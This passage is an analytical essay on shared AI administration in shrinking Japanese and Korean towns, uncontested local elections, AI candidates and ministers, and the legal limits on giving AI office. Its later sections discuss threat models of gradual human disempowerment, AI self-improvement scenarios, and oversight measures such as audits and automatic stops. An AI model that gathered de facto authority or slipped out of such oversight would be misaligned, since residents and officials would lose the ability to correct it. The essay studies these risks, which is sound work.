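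Standard records make it easier for a town to switch suppliers, which strengthens its bargaining position. But national specifications determine what the records contain. If the specifications have no field for seasonal work, a shared AI system that relies on these records will not take it into account in any town.

The state is moving municipal systems to its Government Cloud at the same time. The cloud consists of commercial data centres that meet the state's requirements. In late 2025 the providers were Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the Japanese company Sakura was preparing to join. In *ガバメントクラウドでの生成AI活用とガバナンス*, 山本 (2025), the Digital Agency's chief cloud officer, describes the two changes together as updating the whole country's systems at once.

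### Korea's common platform

South Korea has gone further towards a single system. The interior ministry and the National Information Society Agency (NIA) built a government-wide AI platform in a state data centre in Daegu. It offers about 30 generative models, software from Samsung SDS and Naver, and searchable databases of laws and manuals, according to *공공 AX 기반 행정 혁신 전략* (신지인, 2026). 신지인, who works for a municipal corporation near Seoul, recommends the platform to small public bodies because they can connect to it for free and can't afford to build their own.

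Local officials can reach the platform through a chat service on the government's internal network. Since July 2026 the service has included a legal assistant open to every central and local official. The government built the assistant in about a month and treats its answers as material for review, not as final legal judgements, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *공무원이 직접 만든 'AI 법령 비서' 시범 개시* (2026). Offices can also link their own applications to the platform's models and databases. We cannot infer from open access how many depopulating counties use these services.

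A shared system can also fail everywhere at once. In September 2025, a fire that began while workers were moving batteries stopped all 709 government systems housed at the state data centre in Daejeon. Full recovery took 95 days, according to the National AI Strategy Committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스·혁신 추진방향* (2026). The AI platform is at a centre in another city run by the same agency. During such a failure, a county needs officials who can do the work without the system.

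### Who can do what

The routes differ most in who chooses the model and who writes the instructions. Several entries below, especially those on logs and shutdown, are inferences from who runs the system.

| Route | Chooses the model | Writes the instructions | Holds the data | Sees the logs | Can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's service | Supplier, perhaps with a list for the town | Supplier and town staff | Supplier | Supplier; the town if the contract allows | Supplier |
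| Joint purchase | Supplier, within the group's specification | Supplier and group; members may adapt some | Usually the supplier | Depends on the joint contract | Supplier |
| Tokyo's A1 | GovTech Tokyo | Whoever builds the application | Platform, in separate environments | GovTech Tokyo, perhaps also the municipality | GovTech Tokyo |
| Gennai search trial | Digital Agency | Digital Agency | Digital Agency, on the Government Cloud | Digital Agency | Digital Agency |
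| Gennai's code, run locally | Town or its contractor | Town or its contractor | Town or its contractor | Town or its contractor | Town or its contractor |
| Korea's platform | Ministry and NIA; offices pick from their list | Ministries for shared tools, offices for their own | State data centre | Platform's operators | Ministry |

A town can also stop using any of these systems once its contract allows, but that is little help if the clerks who used to do the work have retired and nobody has replaced them.

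### One rule changes in forty towns

Suppose 40 towns share software that checks claims for the heating allowance, and each town receives 100 claims a winter. Because the software compares the past year's income with the limit, it wrongly refuses five people in each town who have recently lost work, or 200 in all. The supplier decides to use the last three months' pay multiplied by four instead. After one overnight update, the new rule applies in all 40 towns.

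After the update, the widow and the other 199 people wrongly refused get their allowances. But six of the towns depend on orchards, where many people earn most of their income at harvest. In December, an estimate of their annual income based on the last three months will be too high. If the software now wrongly refuses 30 claims in each of these towns, total errors still fall from 200 to 180, so a supplier who checks only the total will think the update worked. In the orchard towns, the error rate has risen from 5% to 30%.

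Separate systems would have avoided this, but each of the 40 towns would then have had to find and fix the widow's problem alone, and most of them probably would not have done so. Sharing also speeds up the next repair, because once one orchard town complains, the supplier can correct the rule for all six.

The state should define income if a national statute creates the allowance, and the town assemblies should define it if the towns created the allowance by ordinance. The supplier should not have made this choice, but it can do so through an update without the state or the assemblies noticing.

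The towns could insist that the supplier test the new rule on last winter's claims before the update and send each town the answers that changed. An official in an orchard town would have 35 to read, which might take a morning, and would soon see what the refused claimants had in common. The town could then keep the old rule until the supplier fixed the new one. The supplier should run the same test when it replaces a generative model, because a new model can change the answers even if the rules stay the same.

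### Mergers, joint offices and transfers

Japan has tried a more drastic answer to small offices, which is to merge municipalities. Between 1999 and 2010, state-encouraged mergers cut their number from about 3,200 to about 1,700. A merged city can employ an engineer that none of the original municipalities could afford. But if a village of 1,500 people joins a city of 60,000, its residents make up about 2% of the new electorate and no longer have a mayor of their own.

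Other arrangements let the village remain a municipality. Municipalities can form a joint body with its own assembly, as many do for fire services and waste. They can also entrust a task to the prefecture, which then takes over the legal authority for it. Since 2014, a prefecture has also been able to carry out a task in the municipality's name, and the municipality keeps the authority.

Shared AI most resembles this last arrangement, since someone else does part of the work and the mayor still signs. But the town and prefectural assemblies must both approve an agreement before the prefecture can act in the town's name, while a software subscription usually needs only a line in the budget, even if it affects as many decisions.

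AI also provides less help than shared staff. A prefecture that takes over bridge inspection can send an engineer, and a joint welfare office can send someone to visit a family. Software can help either with the records. Sharing people is therefore the better remedy for a town short of specialists.

Japan's current Local Government System Research Council, the 34th, is considering AI as part of its work. In May 2026, its general meeting received a paper on how municipalities might use and control AI agents. A June paper for its subcommittee covered the standardised systems, which the ministry expects will make it easier for several municipalities to outsource work together.

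The main Korean merger plans of 2025 and 2026 would do little for a short-staffed county office. They would join metropolitan cities to neighbouring provinces, such as Daejeon to South Chungcheong and Gwangju to South Jeolla, but leave the provinces' counties in place. A larger province might run better shared services, but each county would still have the same duties and the same staff. A separate proposal was to merge the city of Jeonju with Wanju, the county around it, but Wanju was gaining residents.

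### What small towns lose and gain

On all these routes, a company or a public body makes the important choices, so it is much more plausible that control passes to suppliers and ministries than to AI. Some of the ministry's advisers would welcome more central direction. One argued in June 2025 that, with fewer staff, municipalities will have to share their administrative work and should use their own ingenuity only within that framework. A month later, another participant warned the state not to hold back municipalities that are ahead.

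Many small towns had little control to lose. A town with no computer specialist already depended on the company that maintained its tax system, and national law set most of the rules in that system. For these tasks, sharing an AI system mostly replaces one outsider with another. Towns lose more control where they make their own rules, as they do for nursery places, local grants and plans.

Korean evidence also suggests that ministries don't decide everything. Lee and Eom concluded from municipal innovation plans that central strategy influenced AI projects only indirectly and that local conditions mattered more. Their finding concerns which projects a county chooses, but a county can choose its own project and still run it on a platform whose models it did not select and can't change.

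Sharing a system can also let small towns check software in a way they couldn't before. If 40 towns each sampled three approvals a month and pooled the results, they would have 1,440 cases in a year, and finding no errors would suggest an average error rate below about 0.2%. They would still need to compare different kinds of town, because a low average can hide a fault that affects only some of them.

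The working group suggested that several municipalities could share an adviser on AI, or that a prefecture could hire one and send them to its towns. The adviser could read the contracts and logs and insist on a test before each update. A supplier might ignore such a demand from one village, but would find it harder to refuse 40 customers at once.

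## Could AI stand in for a missing mayor or assembly?

If a supplier won't fix a shared system, the mayors and assemblies of the towns that use it have to decide what to do. In small Japanese towns, fewer and fewer people want these posts. Many mayors run unopposed, and some assemblies have more seats than candidates. AI already drafts answers to assembly questions, so giving it a seat may seem a small step.

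### Japan's uncontested elections

When a Japanese local election has no more candidates than seats, every candidate wins without a vote. In 2025 this happened in 91 of 248 elections for town and village heads (37%) and in 61 of 251 for city and ward mayors (24%), according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省). In Motegi, a shrinking town in Tochigi Prefecture, the 72-year-old mayor won a seventh term in 2026, his fourth in a row without an opponent, according to 下野新聞's *茂木町長選、現職の古口氏が７選*.

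Almost all of these towns have a mayor. At the end of 2025, only one of the 926 posts of town or village head was vacant, and five of 1,741 across all municipalities. The towns lack challengers for the post, sometimes because residents are happy with the mayor they have.

The shortage of candidates is worse for assemblies. In the nationwide local elections of April 2023, candidates won 30.3% of town and village assembly seats without a vote, up from 23.3% in 2019 and 2.6% in 1967, according to figures submitted to a council of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In ordinary cities the share was 3.6%. Of the 123 towns and villages that held no vote, 20 could not fill every seat. Together they were 22 members short, so nearly all lacked just one.

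Many municipalities vote on other dates. *One in Four Town and Village Elections in Japan Going Uncontested* reports that 254 of 926 town and village assemblies (27.4%) had no contest in the four years to April 2023, and 31 were short of members. In 2011–15, 20.4% had no contest and 10 were short of members. 時事通信's *町村議選「3分の1で無投票も」 議会に検証組織求める* (2024) reports that another 299 had only one more candidate than seats, and that 34.1% will have no contest in the four years to April 2027 if the trend continues. The number of vacant town and village seats, including those left empty by deaths and resignations, rose from 176 to 249 (2.3% of the total) during 2025.

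Depopulation explains only part of this. The 123 places without a vote in 2023 include Pippu and the mountain village of Ueno, but also Kawakita in Ishikawa Prefecture, where the adult population is expected to grow until about 2035, according to the projections used by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The 123 had 1,291 seats and about 701,000 people aged 25 or over, the minimum age for standing. That is 543 potential candidates per seat, and there would still be 377 in 2050 if the number of seats stayed the same. A few tiny villages may run out of people, but most places have enough adults and can't persuade enough of them to stand.

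Low pay is one reason few people run for these assemblies. The national association of town and village assembly chairs suggests setting members' pay by comparing their working days with the mayor's 305. A member who works 100 days would then get just under a third of the mayor's salary. AI could make the job easier by reducing the time members spend reading bills and preparing questions, but that time counts toward their working days, so the formula would also reduce their pay. A town that wanted more candidates would have to keep pay the same when the hours fell.

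A Japanese assembly needs only half its members to meet, and the law requires a special election only when more than a sixth of the seats are empty, so an assembly of ten can carry on with nine. If an assembly can't meet, the mayor may decide in its place and must report the decision at the next session.

### Why Korean seats go uncontested

In South Korea's local elections of June 2026, 511 candidates won without a vote, up from 490 in 2022, according to a National Assembly Research Service paper reprinted by 경기도의회 (2026), the Gyeonggi provincial council. Of these, 311 won district seats on municipal councils, 109 won seats on provincial or metropolitan councils, and 88 entered municipal councils from party lists. Only three won office as heads of municipalities.

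Those three head Siheung, a city of more than half a million near Seoul, and two districts of Gwangju, none of which is a rural county. Seoul had the most uncontested winners of any region, with 108.

The main cause of uncontested seats is party strategy. In a district that elects two councillors, the two big parties often nominate one candidate each, and smaller parties see no point in competing. In regions that one party dominates, the other often nominates nobody. In North Jeolla, 66% of provincial assembly districts were uncontested (Cho, 2026, *Are there politicians being elected in a ‘walkover’ without a vote?*). The number of uncontested municipal districts with three or more seats rose from 6 to 26 between the two elections, even though larger districts are a popular remedy.

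In Korea, depopulation also threatens local representation through the redrawing of constituencies. Seventeen constituencies for provincial and metropolitan councils, including rural Yeoncheon and Okcheon, have fallen below the minimum population, according to The Korea Times' *Korea’s shrinking population closes schools, reshapes electoral maps*. If parliament merges them with their neighbours, a shrinking county could lose its own seat on the provincial council even if it has plenty of candidates.

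Uncontested candidates in Korea are not allowed to campaign, so residents learn little about them. One proposed reform is a yes-or-no vote on a lone candidate, which Korea already requires in presidential elections. Residents could then reject the candidate, but the town would have to find another.

### Okawa considers doing without an assembly

Okawa, a village of about 400 people in the mountains of Kōchi Prefecture, has six assembly seats. In 2017, fearing that too few people would stand at the next election, it began studying whether a meeting of all voters could replace the assembly. When the prefecture set up a joint group with the village that June, it explained that the village wanted to keep its assembly but also to be ready for the unexpected.

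Japan's Local Autonomy Act lets a town or village replace its assembly with a general meeting of voters by passing an ordinance. Only Utsuki, an island village of about 60 people south of Tokyo, has done so since the act took effect in 1947. It governed itself through such a meeting in the early 1950s.

The rules for assemblies apply to the meeting as far as possible, so half the voters would presumably have to attend. According to Kochi Prefecture, the joint group sent a questionnaire to 361 villagers, 143 of whom were 70 or older. If all 361 were voters, 181 people would have had to travel to each meeting across a mountainous village of 95 square kilometres. AI could have explained the budget to them beforehand, but it could not have helped them make the journey.

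The questionnaire also showed that the assembly might be easier to save than the village had feared. The assembly had only six seats, and 20 of the 230 respondents seem to have answered a question about what they would need in order to serve.

One obstacle was the ban on assembly members doing business with the village. The ban also covers officers of organisations that work mainly for the village, and public bodies make up much of Okawa's economy. In December 2017, Okawa asked the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) to clarify whether the ban applied to groups that receive subsidies or run public facilities. The village also proposed relaxing the rule for non-profit organisations in return for stricter audits.

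Okawa kept its assembly. In 2019 seven people stood for the six seats, so the village held a vote. Easier rules and a great deal of publicity may have helped to produce that contest. Parliament relaxed the business rules nationally in 2022, and sole traders on an assembly can now do a limited amount of work for their municipality, but Okawa's 2023 election was again uncontested.

Okawa's study also led the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) to convene a group on the future of small assemblies. In 2018 the group proposed two models, neither of which became law. One had a few full-time members paid a living wage, and the other had many part-time members with lighter duties and looser rules on outside work. Okawa worried that the smaller assembly in the first model would represent fewer opinions, and that villagers would not give up a secure living for a job they could lose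 at the next election. The village also needed its few working-age people in farming and other industries.

### Yamakoshi's digital villagers

Yamakoshi brought in people from outside. An earthquake in 2004 forced the whole village to evacuate, and in 2005 it merged into the city of Nagaoka, in Niigata Prefecture. Its population has fallen from about 2,200 to about 800, according to CLAIR's *Neo Yamakoshi Village Project*. In December 2021 a residents' group began selling digital pictures of the ornamental carp the area is famous for. Each picture is a token recorded on a blockchain, a shared online ledger, and serves as a digital residence card.

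The project had 850 registered digital villagers by 2022, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and later more than 1,600, according to CLAIR. They discussed the area's future online, proposed activities and voted on them with residents. Winning proposals could receive part of the money from token sales. The residents' group ran the project and received a state grant of 9.83 million yen in its first year.

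Yuri Group's *Digital Citizens Wanted* presents this as a role in local decision making, which is fair if it means decisions about the project's own activities. The token holders could not set a tax, close a school or change a bus subsidy, because those decisions belong to Nagaoka's mayor and assembly or to bodies that answer to them. A digital villager living in Osaka also cannot vote in Nagaoka's elections.

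The limit is sensible because the 1,600 digital villagers could outvote all 800 residents in any joint vote. That matters little when they are choosing which event to fund, but it would matter a great deal if they were choosing which road to stop clearing of snow. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications described token ownership among residents, at 1.67% or about 13 people, as high by world standards.

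The project's main benefit may be the people it attracts. Some digital villagers now visit regularly and have joined in local work. A place with too few volunteers needs that help, which software can't supply, more than it needs extra votes.

### AI on the ballot

In April 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a Tokyo suburb of nearly 150,000 people, and promised policies led by AI. His posters showed a silver robot with a woman's features, but Matsuda was the legal candidate and would have held the office. He proposed using AI to analyse the budget and residents' petitions. He came last of three candidates with 4,013 votes, about 9%, while the incumbent won more than 34,000.

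In 2025 a Japanese party went further and announced that an AI would lead it, though the post carried no public power. Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor of the shrinking city of Akitakata in Hiroshima Prefecture, had founded the party, the Path to Rebirth (再生の道), that January. He stepped down after it won no seats in that summer's elections for the Tokyo assembly and the upper house of parliament. His successor, a doctoral student named Koki Okumura, announced the AI leader in September, but remained the formal leader and called himself the AI's assistant. The AI was to help decide matters such as how to share resources among members, but not to direct their political activities. The announcement needed no change in the law because a party can organise itself more or less as it likes.

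Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, had more success by running as himself, which gave voters a person to judge. In the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, an AI version of him answered voters' questions online, and he used software to sort their suggestions for his manifesto. This helped him hear from more voters than he could have met. He came fifth with about 155,000 votes and won a seat in the upper house the next year.

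The best-known Korean cases involve avatars. During the 2021–22 presidential campaign, Yoon Suk-yeol's team created "AI Yoon", a video likeness that answered questions with lines written by his staff. Shortly before the June 2022 local elections, a video circulated in which AI Yoon appeared to endorse a candidate for head of Namhae, a depopulating county on the south coast. Yoon was president by then and legally required to stay neutral. The candidate lost, and parliament later banned deepfake campaign videos in the 90 days before an election. The avatar had no views or powers of its own, but voters could have mistaken its words for the president's.

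### Albania's AI minister

Albania seems to have gone furthest. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as minister for public procurement. Diella had started that year as an assistant that helped people obtain official documents on the government's website. Rama promised that it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption.

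Rama remained legally responsible for Diella. The president's decree put him, as prime minister, in charge of creating and running it, and did not appoint it as an ordinary minister. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional and challenged it in the Constitutional Court.

The state's information technology agency built Diella with Microsoft. In December 2025 the agency's director and deputy director were under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders. The accusations were unproven and did not concern Diella. But they show the weak point in Rama's promise, because although an AI can't take a bribe, the people who write its instructions, choose its data and carry out its decisions can.

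Albania has nearly 2.4 million people and no lack of candidates for ministerial posts. Rama wanted to fight corruption, so the case has little bearing on whether AI could fill a post that nobody wants.

### Would voters accept it?

There is little survey evidence from Japan and Korea. Naomi Aoki's experiments in Japan concerned chatbots and care plans, and people who trust a chatbot to answer questions about rubbish collection may not want AI to do a mayor's job. Matsuda's 9% of the vote in Tama is at best a rough guide to public support, because some people may have voted for him only because they disliked the other two candidates.

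In the best-known survey, Spain's IE University questioned people in eleven countries, including China and the United States, in 2021 and found that 51% of European respondents favoured replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. European support was highest in Spain, at about two-thirds, while about two-thirds of British respondents were opposed. The question did not specify who would program the algorithm or how voters could remove it, so many respondents may have been expressing irritation with politicians. A survey would be more useful to a depopulating town if residents had to choose between an AI, an unopposed mayor and a merger with a neighbouring city.

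### What the law would have to allow

Japan's constitution requires every municipality to have an assembly and its residents to elect the assembly members and mayor directly. Appointing an AI to either role would therefore need a constitutional amendment, which requires approval by two-thirds of each house of parliament and a majority in a referendum. Japan has never amended its constitution. Replacing an assembly with a meeting of all voters, as Okawa considered, is generally considered constitutional because it gives residents more direct power.

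Before an AI could be elected, Parliament would also have to give it some legal status and rewrite the election law. Candidates must be Japanese citizens aged at least 25, and an AI is not a citizen or even a legal person that can own property or be sued. Even if Parliament made these changes, courts might rule that the people's constitutional right to choose public officials means choosing human beings.

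South Korea's constitution also requires an elected council, but it leaves the method of choosing municipal heads to statute. The Local Autonomy Act provides for other arrangements, under a separate law and after a local referendum, so a county's council might be able to choose its head. Handing the post to software would be much harder. In 2016 the Constitutional Court treated voting for local heads as a constitutional right, although it upheld the rule that a lone candidate wins without a vote. Candidates must also be Korean citizens who are at least 18 years old and have lived in the area for 60 days.

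Matsuda's plan avoided most of these obstacles because a person would have held the office and taken the AI's advice. But Japan's Local Autonomy Act requires the mayor to act on his or her own judgement and responsibility, so a mayor who promised to sign whatever the software proposed would arguably break the law. This rule would be difficult to enforce, because outsiders could not easily tell such a mayor from one who always agrees with the advice because it is good.

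One argument for an AI mayor is that a human mayor elected unopposed also has little democratic legitimacy. Motegi's last four mayoral elections were uncontested, so residents did not vote. But they could find a challenger next time, and they can force a recall vote if a third of the electorate signs a petition. To have the same power over an AI mayor, they would need to be able to remove both the software and whoever controls it.

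Under Japanese law, when a mayor dies, resigns or is too ill to work, the deputy mayor takes over, or a designated official if there is no deputy. If the post is vacant, voters choose a new mayor within weeks. In Hachirōgata, a small town in Akita Prefecture, the mayor was unconscious and could not resign, so the assembly had to pass a vote of no confidence to remove him. In October 2026 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications advised that a municipality may treat the post as vacant if medical evidence shows no prospect of recovery in the near future. An AI could have drafted the Hachirōgata mayor's letters while he was unconscious, but the town needed a lawful way to hold an election.

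## Does doing the work lead to holding authority?

In both countries a human being has to hold elected office, but that person can sign whatever software prepares. In a depopulating locality this could become the normal way of governing without anyone choosing it. The argument has five steps:

1. Posts in the town hall fall vacant and nobody suitable applies.
2. AI takes over the missing officials' work.
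3. The officials who remain lose the ability to check the AI or do without it.
4. Residents become too few to notice mistakes and force a change.
5. What happens in the town therefore depends on AI, whatever the law says.

The conclusion is about practical control. The mayor keeps formal authority throughout, so this could happen without parliament changing any law. Nobody appears to have documented a town going through all five steps, and most of the writing on the question is theoretical and concerns whole countries.

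### Why states need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the general argument that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power, as institutions replace people with AI in one function after another.

People influence institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because institutions can't run without them. A state needs people to staff its offices, pay its taxes and serve in its army, which gives it reasons to educate them and not to provoke them too far. Officials apply the law with some judgement and can refuse an order, and even a dictator needs human police. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because no state has ever been without it.

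Their nearest real example is the rentier state, which depends less on its citizens because it lives on oil or similar income. Any government could be in that position if AI did most of the work and generated most of the revenue. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI for advice on what the law is and how to change it, and the people overseeing that AI might need more AI to understand it. Remedies could make things worse. For example, if the state supported everyone whose job had gone, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

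Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss local government, and some of their argument doesn't fit it. They expect competition to force states to automate, since a state that refuses may fall behind its rivals. Villages face no comparable threat from their neighbors, and they automate because they lack staff or because a ministry tells them to.

The tax argument is also weaker for a village than it first looks. Many depopulating municipalities already get much of their money from the national government, so the rentier theory predicts that they already neglect their residents. 大杉 and 坂本 found officials in Ueno serving residents closely, which is a small piece of evidence against that prediction. Japan's main transfer to municipalities also depends partly on population, so a village that drives its residents away loses income.

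The argument about staff, however, is stronger for a village than for a country. A ministry official in Tokyo who cuts a rural bus service will probably never meet anyone who used it, but a village official may have to explain the cut to her own mother. If software does her job, the village loses that restraint, which elections do not replace.

### Clerks, regents and vacancies

Doing administrative work does not by itself confer authority. A clerk who has assessed land tax for thirty years still can't set the tax rate, even if the office can't run without them, because that power comes from a statute and an election.

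In the past, people who ran a government in someone else's name sometimes took the formal title and sometimes did not. In thirteenth-century Japan, the Hōjō family governed as regents for largely powerless shoguns and never took the title themselves. In eighth-century France, the palace officials who ran the kingdom eventually deposed the king and took the crown. Both had practical control long before any legal document recorded it. But they also had land, soldiers and relatives to promote, and they used the work to pursue their own ambitions. A program that drafts bus budgets has none of these, but its supplier does have interests, which is one reason to expect control to pass to suppliers before it passes to AI.

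Parliament could also grant authority to AI deliberately. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), a policy paper from Japan's governing party, calls for the government to redesign its procedures, staffing and powers on the assumption that AI is always running. It lists municipal administration among the fields with the most to gain. It also says that people must keep final responsibility, and, as a party paper, it does not change anyone's legal powers. If authority did move this way, residents could at least hold someone responsible for the vote.

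Vacancies make the argument look stronger than it is. When a town uses AI to examine photographs of bridges because it could not hire an engineer, no one loses power, and perhaps no one examined the bridges before. Japanese municipalities have also kept their total staff roughly constant, so for now they mostly lack specialists.

The expectation that AI will replace staff could make the next vacancy harder to fill. Kulveit and colleagues predict that people and employers will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, even before it can replace them. A student who hears that software will soon run the village office has little reason to sit its entrance examination, and if nobody applies, the office buys the software. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes the same mechanism using the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because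 its customers believe it will.

AI could also let a town's officials exercise more judgement than they do now. Officials who no longer type minutes could have time to work out which bridges to keep, but only if the town still employs them. A village that gives AI to its ten officials may govern itself better, while one that uses the same product to get by with three probably won't.

### Can people keep control without checking everything?

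The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that AI can become more capable without gaining power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, because organisations change slowly. They also expect AI to keep getting more capable, and they predict that more and more human jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and controlling how it does it.

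Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person who must approve every result tends to start approving them without checking, or loses out to a competitor who skips the check. They prefer methods from engineering and computer security, such as regular audits, alarms for unusual results, automatic stops, narrow permissions and reversible actions. In a town hall, the heating allowance system could stop automatically if refusals doubled from one winter to the next. It could be allowed to read tax records but not change them, and households could have a month to object before an existing payment ended.

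These measures would help a lot with benefits, and they suit an office with little time. They are less useful for plans, because a town can correct a wrong payment but can't easily reopen a school after the teachers and families have left. An automatic stop also requires someone who can take over the work. If the allowance system halts in January and no one can calculate the payments by hand, the village avoids wrong payments but leaves houses unheated.

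Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the market to discourage badly controlled AI, because it makes too many mistakes to be worth using. That pressure is weaker on a town hall, since residents can't switch to another one without moving. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets work poorly when harm is hard to trace. A self-driving car's failure is obvious after a crash, but researchers still argue about what social media has done to its users. A wrongly refused allowance is closer to the social media case, because the letter looks exactly like a correct refusal.

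*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a 2026 paper in which Subramanyam Sahoo extends the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. In Sahoo's account, human inefficiency leads institutions to delegate more to AI, people's skills waste away, and resistance becomes harder until nobody can reverse the process. The post accepts that skills waste away but disagrees about the timing, because in a depopulating town the loss often comes before the AI. If the last engineer retired in 2015 and the software arrived in 2026, AI did not cause the loss, though it may make it permanent by removing the pressure to hire another engineer.

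### The argument between the two camps

Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have debated Kulveit and colleagues in print. They come closest in a comment on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has a similar theory that smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. They regard harms such as inequality, concentrated power and democratic decline as very serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

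Narayanan and Kapoor's main published dispute is with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses people. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself and become so capable that arguments about what it can't do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on AI's power lie outside the software, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They admit that they may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself. Narayanan (2026) still defended the normal technology framework this July in *What will be left for us to work on?*, with the same exception.

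*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a technology can take effect gradually and still be unlike earlier ones. This seems right, and it matters for towns because a staff that shrinks by one person a year gives everyone time to adapt but can still eventually have no one left.

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the magazine Asterisk published in November 2025, both camps oppose giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems, including government decision-making. The *AI 2027* side might accept handing over important decisions later, after rigorous proof that the AI is safe. Their shared position clearly rules out an AI mayor, but it is less clear whether it rules out an office where three tired officials approve everything the AI proposes.

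For a village, the most important question in this dispute is how strong the outside limits on AI are. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call institutions an important source of stability that also needs serious reform. If institutions are what limit AI, those limits are weakest where the institution consists of three people.

### Fewer people to object

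The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that an organisation can decline unnoticed when its most demanding customers leave instead of complaining. Depopulating towns have this problem because the people who move away are often young and educated, and are also the most likely to have read official documents closely.

Faults are also harder to notice where there are few claims. Suppose software gets 2% of claims wrong and one in twenty of the people affected complains. A city with 4,000 claims a year receives four complaints, which may be enough for someone to look for a pattern. A village with 40 claims a year receives one complaint every 25 years. Villagers may complain more readily, since they meet the mayor at the shop, but even if half of those affected complain, the village receives only one complaint every two and a half years. The person who complains will probably get the mistake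 corrected, but complaints that rare don't give anyone a pattern to find. Few reporters are likely to look for one either, since a regional newspaper may cover a village's election but seldom its benefit calculations.

Personal knowledge makes up for part of this. An official who knows that a widow lost her job in the spring will see that the software is wrong before opening the file, but that knowledge is lost when the official leaves the post.

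Jedlička objects more generally that the feedback loops Kulveit and colleagues describe all run in one direction. As AI spreads, people form opinions about it, organise and resist, and the scenario leaves most of this out. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through. The objection is a good one for a country but weaker for a village, which has fewer people to resist. Even so, tiny Okawa prompted a ministry to convene a national study group.

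The national government, the courts and voters elsewhere also remain as checks, so it is hard to imagine humans completely losing control of a single village. But courts can act only if somebody sues, and the national government and voters elsewhere have other concerns. Japan's 532 municipalities with 10,000 residents or fewer have at most 5.3 million people in total, about 4% of the population. City voters might protect them from a bad system, especially if they use it themselves, but they also help pay for rural services and may be content with a cheap one.

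Outside funding can make an AI system that does a village's administrative work either more or less likely to gain authority. It gives a ministry a reason to audit how the village spends the money, and it can pay for an official the village could not otherwise afford. But it also makes residents reluctant to reject a system that comes with the grant.

### Do those who stay have a right to a human official?

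People who remain in a depopulating town have some grounds for a special claim on the state. Many are old, and some stay because they can't afford to move. They also have fewer alternatives than city residents, who can turn to a lawyer, a charity or a friend who once worked in local government if they distrust it. If the state lets their local office lose its staff and then offers software instead, it is asking the people with the least choice to accept an experiment.

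One objection to giving residents a right to an official is the cost. If an official costs 7 million yen a year, a village of 800 that employs 30 officials instead of 3 spends an extra 189 million yen, or about 236,000 yen per resident. Some residents would reasonably prefer a nurse and a better bus service. A right to an official also doesn't ensure that anyone will want the job. And a person in Osaka who loses a benefit through a computer error suffers just as much as a villager does, so it is hard to see why living in a shrinking place should by itself give someone a stronger right to an official.

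The most defensible claim is probably that any resident should be able to reach a person who understands their case and has the power to change the decision when a mistake could do serious harm. That person doesn't have to work in the village, and could come once a week from the prefecture or a neighbouring city. For everything else, a service that works is enough. Providing this access costs more per head in a village than in Osaka, which is a reason for the state to help pay. Naomi Aoki's experiment on care plans suggests that people care about human involvement, but nobody seems to have asked villagers how much of their bus service they would give up for it.

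### An imaginary village

The village in this example and all its figures are hypothetical. It has 800 residents, an elected mayor and six assembly members. Its population stays the same while its staff falls from 30 to 10 to 3. Each year the office makes 2,000 decisions about individual residents, such as tax bills and care services. AI drafts them all, along with the timetable and budget for the village bus. Checking a decision properly takes 15 minutes, and making it without AI takes two hours. Each official works 1,800 hours a year.

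| Staff | Share of staff time to check every decision | Share of staff time to do them all by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 7% |
| 10 | 3% | 22% |
| 3 | 9% | 74% |

The village is so small that even three officials have time to check everything. They could hardly do the work themselves, though, because they also handle water, roads, the assembly and typhoons. They also can't know enough about tax, care insurance and building law to check everything well.

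Suppose the AI proposes ending bus service to the highest hamlet because its records show two passengers a week. The true figure is about fifteen, but the driver knows the regulars and doesn't ask them to scan their cards.

In an office with 30 staff, the transport clerk has ridden the bus and sees at once that the number is wrong. He corrects it, and the proposal never reaches the mayor. If the whole system were unreliable, the office could go back to doing the work by hand while it looked for another system.

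In an office with 10 officials, the clerk in charge of transport also handles tourism and waste, and commutes from the next town. The transport cut gets into the draft budget. A resident of the hamlet tells an assembly member, who checks with the driver, and the mayor restores the funding. The office can still correct the AI in the few fields its officials know well, but in the others it has to call the prefecture or the supplier. It could make urgent payments by hand for a few months, but it would need outside advice to choose a new system.

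With three officials, nobody is specifically responsible for the bus. The mayor hears from the hamlet about the cut and refuses it. She asks the AI for a timetable that keeps the stop and has one within a minute. This is a problem for the argument that work leads to authority, because an obedient AI can make it easier for a mayor with three officials to act on her refusal than it was with ten overworked ones.

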